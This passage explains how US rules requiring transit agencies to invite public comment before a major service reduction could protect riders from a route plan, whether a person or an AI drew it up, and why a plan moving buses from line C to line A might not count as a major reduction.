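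The riders' best legal protection may come from rules that have nothing to do with AI. In the United States, federal law makes transit agencies that receive certain grants have a process to "solicit and consider" public comments before a major reduction in service. This would let the riders comment before the plan starts, whether a person or an AI drew it up, but only if the agency counts the plan as a major reduction. If it looks only at the total hours its buses run, Plan 1 may not qualify, because it moves buses from line C to line A.
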